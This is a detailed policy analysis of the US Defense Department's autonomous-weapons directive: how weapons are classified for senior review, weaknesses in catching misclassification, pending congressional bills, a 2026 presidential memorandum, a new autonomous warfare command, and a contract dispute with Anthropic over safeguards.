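
With that record, an inspector could see that the gun was originally exempt as a drone defence and that a later update let it fire at people unless stopped. The directive requires none of these details.

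The Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group can advise whether a weapon needs senior review, but it is required to do so only when asked by one of the organisations that buy the weapons: a service, Special Operations Command or a defence agency. An office that is confident in a wrong classification has no reason to ask. The directive also does not make the advice binding. The policy chief, who supervises the group and oversees policy on these weapons, could presumably question a classification without a request, but only after hearing about the weapon.

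Human Rights Watch asked in 2023 for more clarity about which person or agency determines whether a weapon needs review. The directive suggests that the organisation that wants the weapon decides, but it doesn't identify which official.

### Why mistakes are hard to catch

An office that finds its weapon exempt avoids two rounds of approval by three senior officials. This can influence the classification even when everyone is honest, because many of the hard cases have two defensible readings, and a programme manager with a delivery date will tend to prefer the one that makes it possible to meet it.

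Senior officials are also more likely to learn about unnecessary referrals than about wrongly claimed exemptions. If a service sends an exempt weapon to senior review, the officials or the working group can point out the mistake and send it back. If a service wrongly treats a weapon as exempt, the officials never see it.

Letting the services classify weapons first is defensible. The semi-autonomous class includes many ordinary guided missiles, and sending them all to three of the department's busiest officials would leave less time for the few cases that need attention. The services also have lawyers who review every weapon, and a commander who uses a misclassified one may have to answer for a civilian's death. A modest fix would be to copy the policy office on every determination for a weapon meant to attack people, which would add some paperwork but no new approvals.

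Classification is hardest to verify for weapons whose class depends on instructions to the user. According to Just Security, some weapons can now operate fully autonomously but are fielded as semi-autonomous by doctrine and policy alone. As with the dual-mode drone, the service may say that nobody intends to use the autonomous function, and an outsider can't test that claim. The maker's brochure is little help because, according to the article, contractors describe their products in whatever terms win contracts.

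Several people outside the buying office might notice a mistake. Testers are best placed to do so because they examine the weapon itself. If a weapon's software changes after initial operational testing, further tests must identify "any new operating states". If an update added a state in which the tower gun picks out people, a competent test should reveal it even if the paperwork still described a drone defence.

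Much of that work depends on the department's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who sets testing standards and decides which checks follow a change. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that this year's Pentagon budget request proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which has a seat on the working group, must monitor and evaluate AI in these weapons. A Government Accountability Office report of 14 October found that the AI office had filled three of its ten authorised posts for responsible AI by February, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI strategy were incomplete. The directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with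 that strategy.

Officials told the watchdog that they were unlikely to fill the posts during a restructuring that followed the office's move under the research and engineering chief. That chief is one of the three officials who approve weapons before development, so the offices of two working group members now answer to the same approver. This suggests that fewer people are available to check whether a service has misclassified a weapon, though it is not evidence that one has.

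Combatant commanders are the last check, because they must keep each exempt weapon within its exemption. To do that, a commander has to know which exemption applies, but the directive does not require the determination to accompany the weapon. A base commander who receives a software update for the tower gun might see only a new menu item.

### What Congress requires

Section 251 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, describing the change and the reasons for it. The notice follows the change, so legislators cannot use it to stop a revision. It goes to the committees, not to the public.

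Section 1066 of the 2025 act requires yearly reports to Congress, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems. These reports are of limited use for catching a wrong classification. If a service wrongly classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous, the department has no reason to list it among its autonomous weapons, so the report is likely to omit it.

Two bills for fiscal year 2027 would go further. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version, S.4784, would write the 2023 senior review into law, according to Liang. The Pentagon could then no longer abolish the review by rewriting its directive. The bill would require weapons to allow supervision by human operators, include a way to intervene or terminate, and keep records of the data and logic used to select targets. It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

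Those records would help investigators find out why a weapon had attacked a particular person. They would be less useful for checking a classification made before the weapon fired, although logs showing that the software selected people by itself would contradict a claim that the weapon was semi-autonomous.

As Liang describes it, the Senate text would not require a person to select each human target. It refers to "ultimate human responsibility" and to supervision, but a gun can be supervised even if it fires at people unless its operator presses stop. The committee also largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the new technology. Small Wars Journal credits the provision to Senator Mark Kelly and says it codifies a policy "which requires human oversight". The policy requires oversight only in the loose sense that people decide to send the weapon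 and answer for the result.

The House bill, H.R.8800, would instead order the Pentagon to update the directive. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the update would have to cover mission planning, because lawmakers worry about AI that generates target lists. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute think tank called this a "big change".

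The 2023 directive regulates weapon systems, so it largely doesn't cover software that gives an operator a list of forty men, unless that software is part of a weapon. Extending the rules to planning would cover the stage at which a machine may first single someone out. But the House text gives the Pentagon more discretion than the Senate text does, so the protection it offers would depend on the rules the department then wrote.

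Neither bill is law. The House passed its bill 216–212 on 22 July. The Senate's 50–46 vote on 14 July fell short of the 60 votes needed to open debate on its bill. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing of 17 November, reports that committee staff are negotiating a compromise and that both bills expire if Congress has not enacted one by 3 January 2027.

Expiry would not necessarily end the effort. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Jack Reed, whose bill with Chris Coons supplied most of the Senate language, is in line to chair the Senate committee. He could put the same text into next year's bill, though the president could still veto it.

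### The rules as of December 2026

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued in June, set a deadline of 3 September for updating the directive. Searches on 4 December 2026 found no new directive, so the 2023 text is still the one to apply.

The department may have updated the directive without publishing it. The White House did not require it to publish the new version, and the same memorandum calls for a classified annex on sensitive issues. But a delay seems more likely, because both earlier versions were public and contractors and allies need to understand the rule. Outsiders cannot enforce the deadline, because under the memorandum's terms it creates no right enforceable in court.

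If the department had issued a new version on the last permitted day, its notice to the defence committees would have been due by 3 October. A legislator can therefore find out whether there is a new version by asking the committee staff. Members of the public have to rely on the department's directives website, where the first page of each directive shows its effective date and what it replaces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that the Pentagon has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since an executive order of September 2025. A new version may therefore carry a different title, and a search should cover both names.

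The memorandum gives little indication of what the update will contain, and does not mention human targets, materiel or operator selection. It requires the update to support the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and to fit the administration's general policy, which includes removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. The phrase "appropriate human oversight" appears once, in a complaint that America's competitors disregard it.

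The memorandum's closest provision on the operator's role is its requirement that AI be "controllable", defined as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A tower gun that fires at people unless stopped could meet that definition, since its operator watches and can intervene. A new directive that required only controllability would therefore protect people less than the operator-selection rule does. However, the memorandum doesn't forbid the department from keeping that rule, and the ordered update to the directive might make only small edits.

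In June, Senator Gallego asked the Pentagon what safeguards would accompany any revision that shortened testing or reduced human judgment. His office set a 26 June deadline for answers to six questions, including how the new text would prevent friendly fire. He was worried that the department would rush the revision. So far it has been too slow instead, but the new text could still be carelessly written.

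The memorandum also requires a yearly review, which CSIS calls the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The 2012 text originally had a five-year deadline for renewal, so only the yearly interval is new. Developing a weapon often takes longer than a year, so a service may make its first determination under one text and its second under another. A gun that was exempt before development might need senior review before fielding, or the reverse. An old determination is reliable only if it states which version of the directive it was made under.

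### Doctrine, public assurances and a new command

The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 looks ahead to AI that initiates actions, but it does not relax the directive. Under the 2023 text, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff publishes joint doctrine "in accordance with this directive", so the doctrine cannot exempt a weapon. It is better evidence of what some planners would like the next directive to accommodate.

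Pentagon officials have publicly described stricter limits than either document contains, including the claim, quoted by NOTUS, that an operator has always been in the loop. If that claim describes actual practice, the new text could require an operator to select any person a weapon attacks, with little immediate effect on operations. Planners would probably object that jamming or faster combat may one day make that impossible. In that case, the officials' assurance covers only current practice, and the public should not treat it as a promise.

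The Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 may also affect who makes the classifications. Led by a four-star officer, it would build and supply autonomous and robotic weapons across the armed forces. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November under which the Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027.

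The command is meant to have "service-like authorities", which may include buying weapons. Under the present directive, the services buy and classify most weapons, while combatant commanders make sure that nobody uses them outside their exemptions. A command that did both would be checking its own classifications in the field. Special Operations Command already does both, but a command devoted to autonomous weapons would presumably handle far more of them.

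The 2023 text also leaves the new command off the list of organisations that must submit weapons for review. This would not exempt its weapons, because the directive applies to every combatant command and the approval requirement does not depend on the buyer. But the department should name the command in the update, if only so that one identifiable official is responsible for requesting the review.

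Congress may have a say, since a new combatant command needs legislation. Liang reads the Senate bill as mandating a similar robotics command, but Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* quotes committee language about "permitting" one, so the bill more likely allows the command than requires it. Without legislation, according to the November memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

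### The dispute with Anthropic

A contract dispute brought the directive to wider public attention. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to let the military put their AI models to "any lawful use". Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

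Just Security reports that the directive's definitions came up in the argument. However, the directive has no class called "fully autonomous". A ship's gun that intercepts missiles under supervision is an autonomous weapon under the directive, but many people would not call it fully autonomous, because its operator can stop it. A drone whose software proposes forty men as targets, all of whom an operator accepts at once, is arguably semi-autonomous. A supplier that refused only "fully autonomous" uses might therefore still allow that drone, depending on the phrase's meaning in its contract.

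The words "any lawful use" in a contract also would not, by themselves, let the supplier object if a service skipped senior review. That review is department policy, not statute. If a service fielded a gun that selects people and had not obtained the required approval, it would breach the directive, but the use would not necessarily be unlawful. The Senate bill would change this by writing senior review into law, so that skipping it would be illegal.

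Memorandum 11 adopted the department's position on the general question. It requires that contracts or other means stop any company from preventing the use of an AI system that troops depend on. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

The department has a serious argument against letting suppliers restrict how it uses their systems. Troops could die if a supplier switched off a system during a battle, and officials answer to Congress and voters, while the companies that set terms of use do not. But a supplier may know better than its customer where a model fails. The department can also rewrite the directive alone, whereas it needs the supplier's agreement to change a limit in a contract. The dispute was partly about whether an internal rule is a sufficient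 restraint, and the order to rewrite that rule came three months later.

### What to look for in a new version

When a new directive appears, a reader can learn most of what matters for human targets from its list of exemptions and a few glossary entries. The changes in the table show how much the rules depend on a few words, but they are hypothetical, and no public draft contains them.

| Change to the 2023 text | Weapon affected | New result |
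|---|---|---|
| "Materiel" disappears from the local-defence exemption | Tower gun that fires at people unless stopped | Ordinary process, if the attack is urgent or massed |
| "Materiel" disappears from the exemption for uncrewed vehicles | Robot that fires automatically at attackers on foot | Ordinary process |
| A semi-autonomous weapon's targets need only be "monitored by an operator" | Tower gun that fires at people unless stopped | Ordinary process, even when there is no urgent attack |
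| "Specific target group" includes everyone of one type in an area | Munition searching a valley for armed people | Ordinary process |
| The condition about autonomous modes disappears | Drone with an autonomous mode that its service promises not to use | Probably the ordinary process |
| Only an operator may select people | Every weapon that selects people by itself | Prohibited |

A press release could describe any of the first five changes as a clarification, so a reader should compare the two texts line by line and then classify the same weapon under each.
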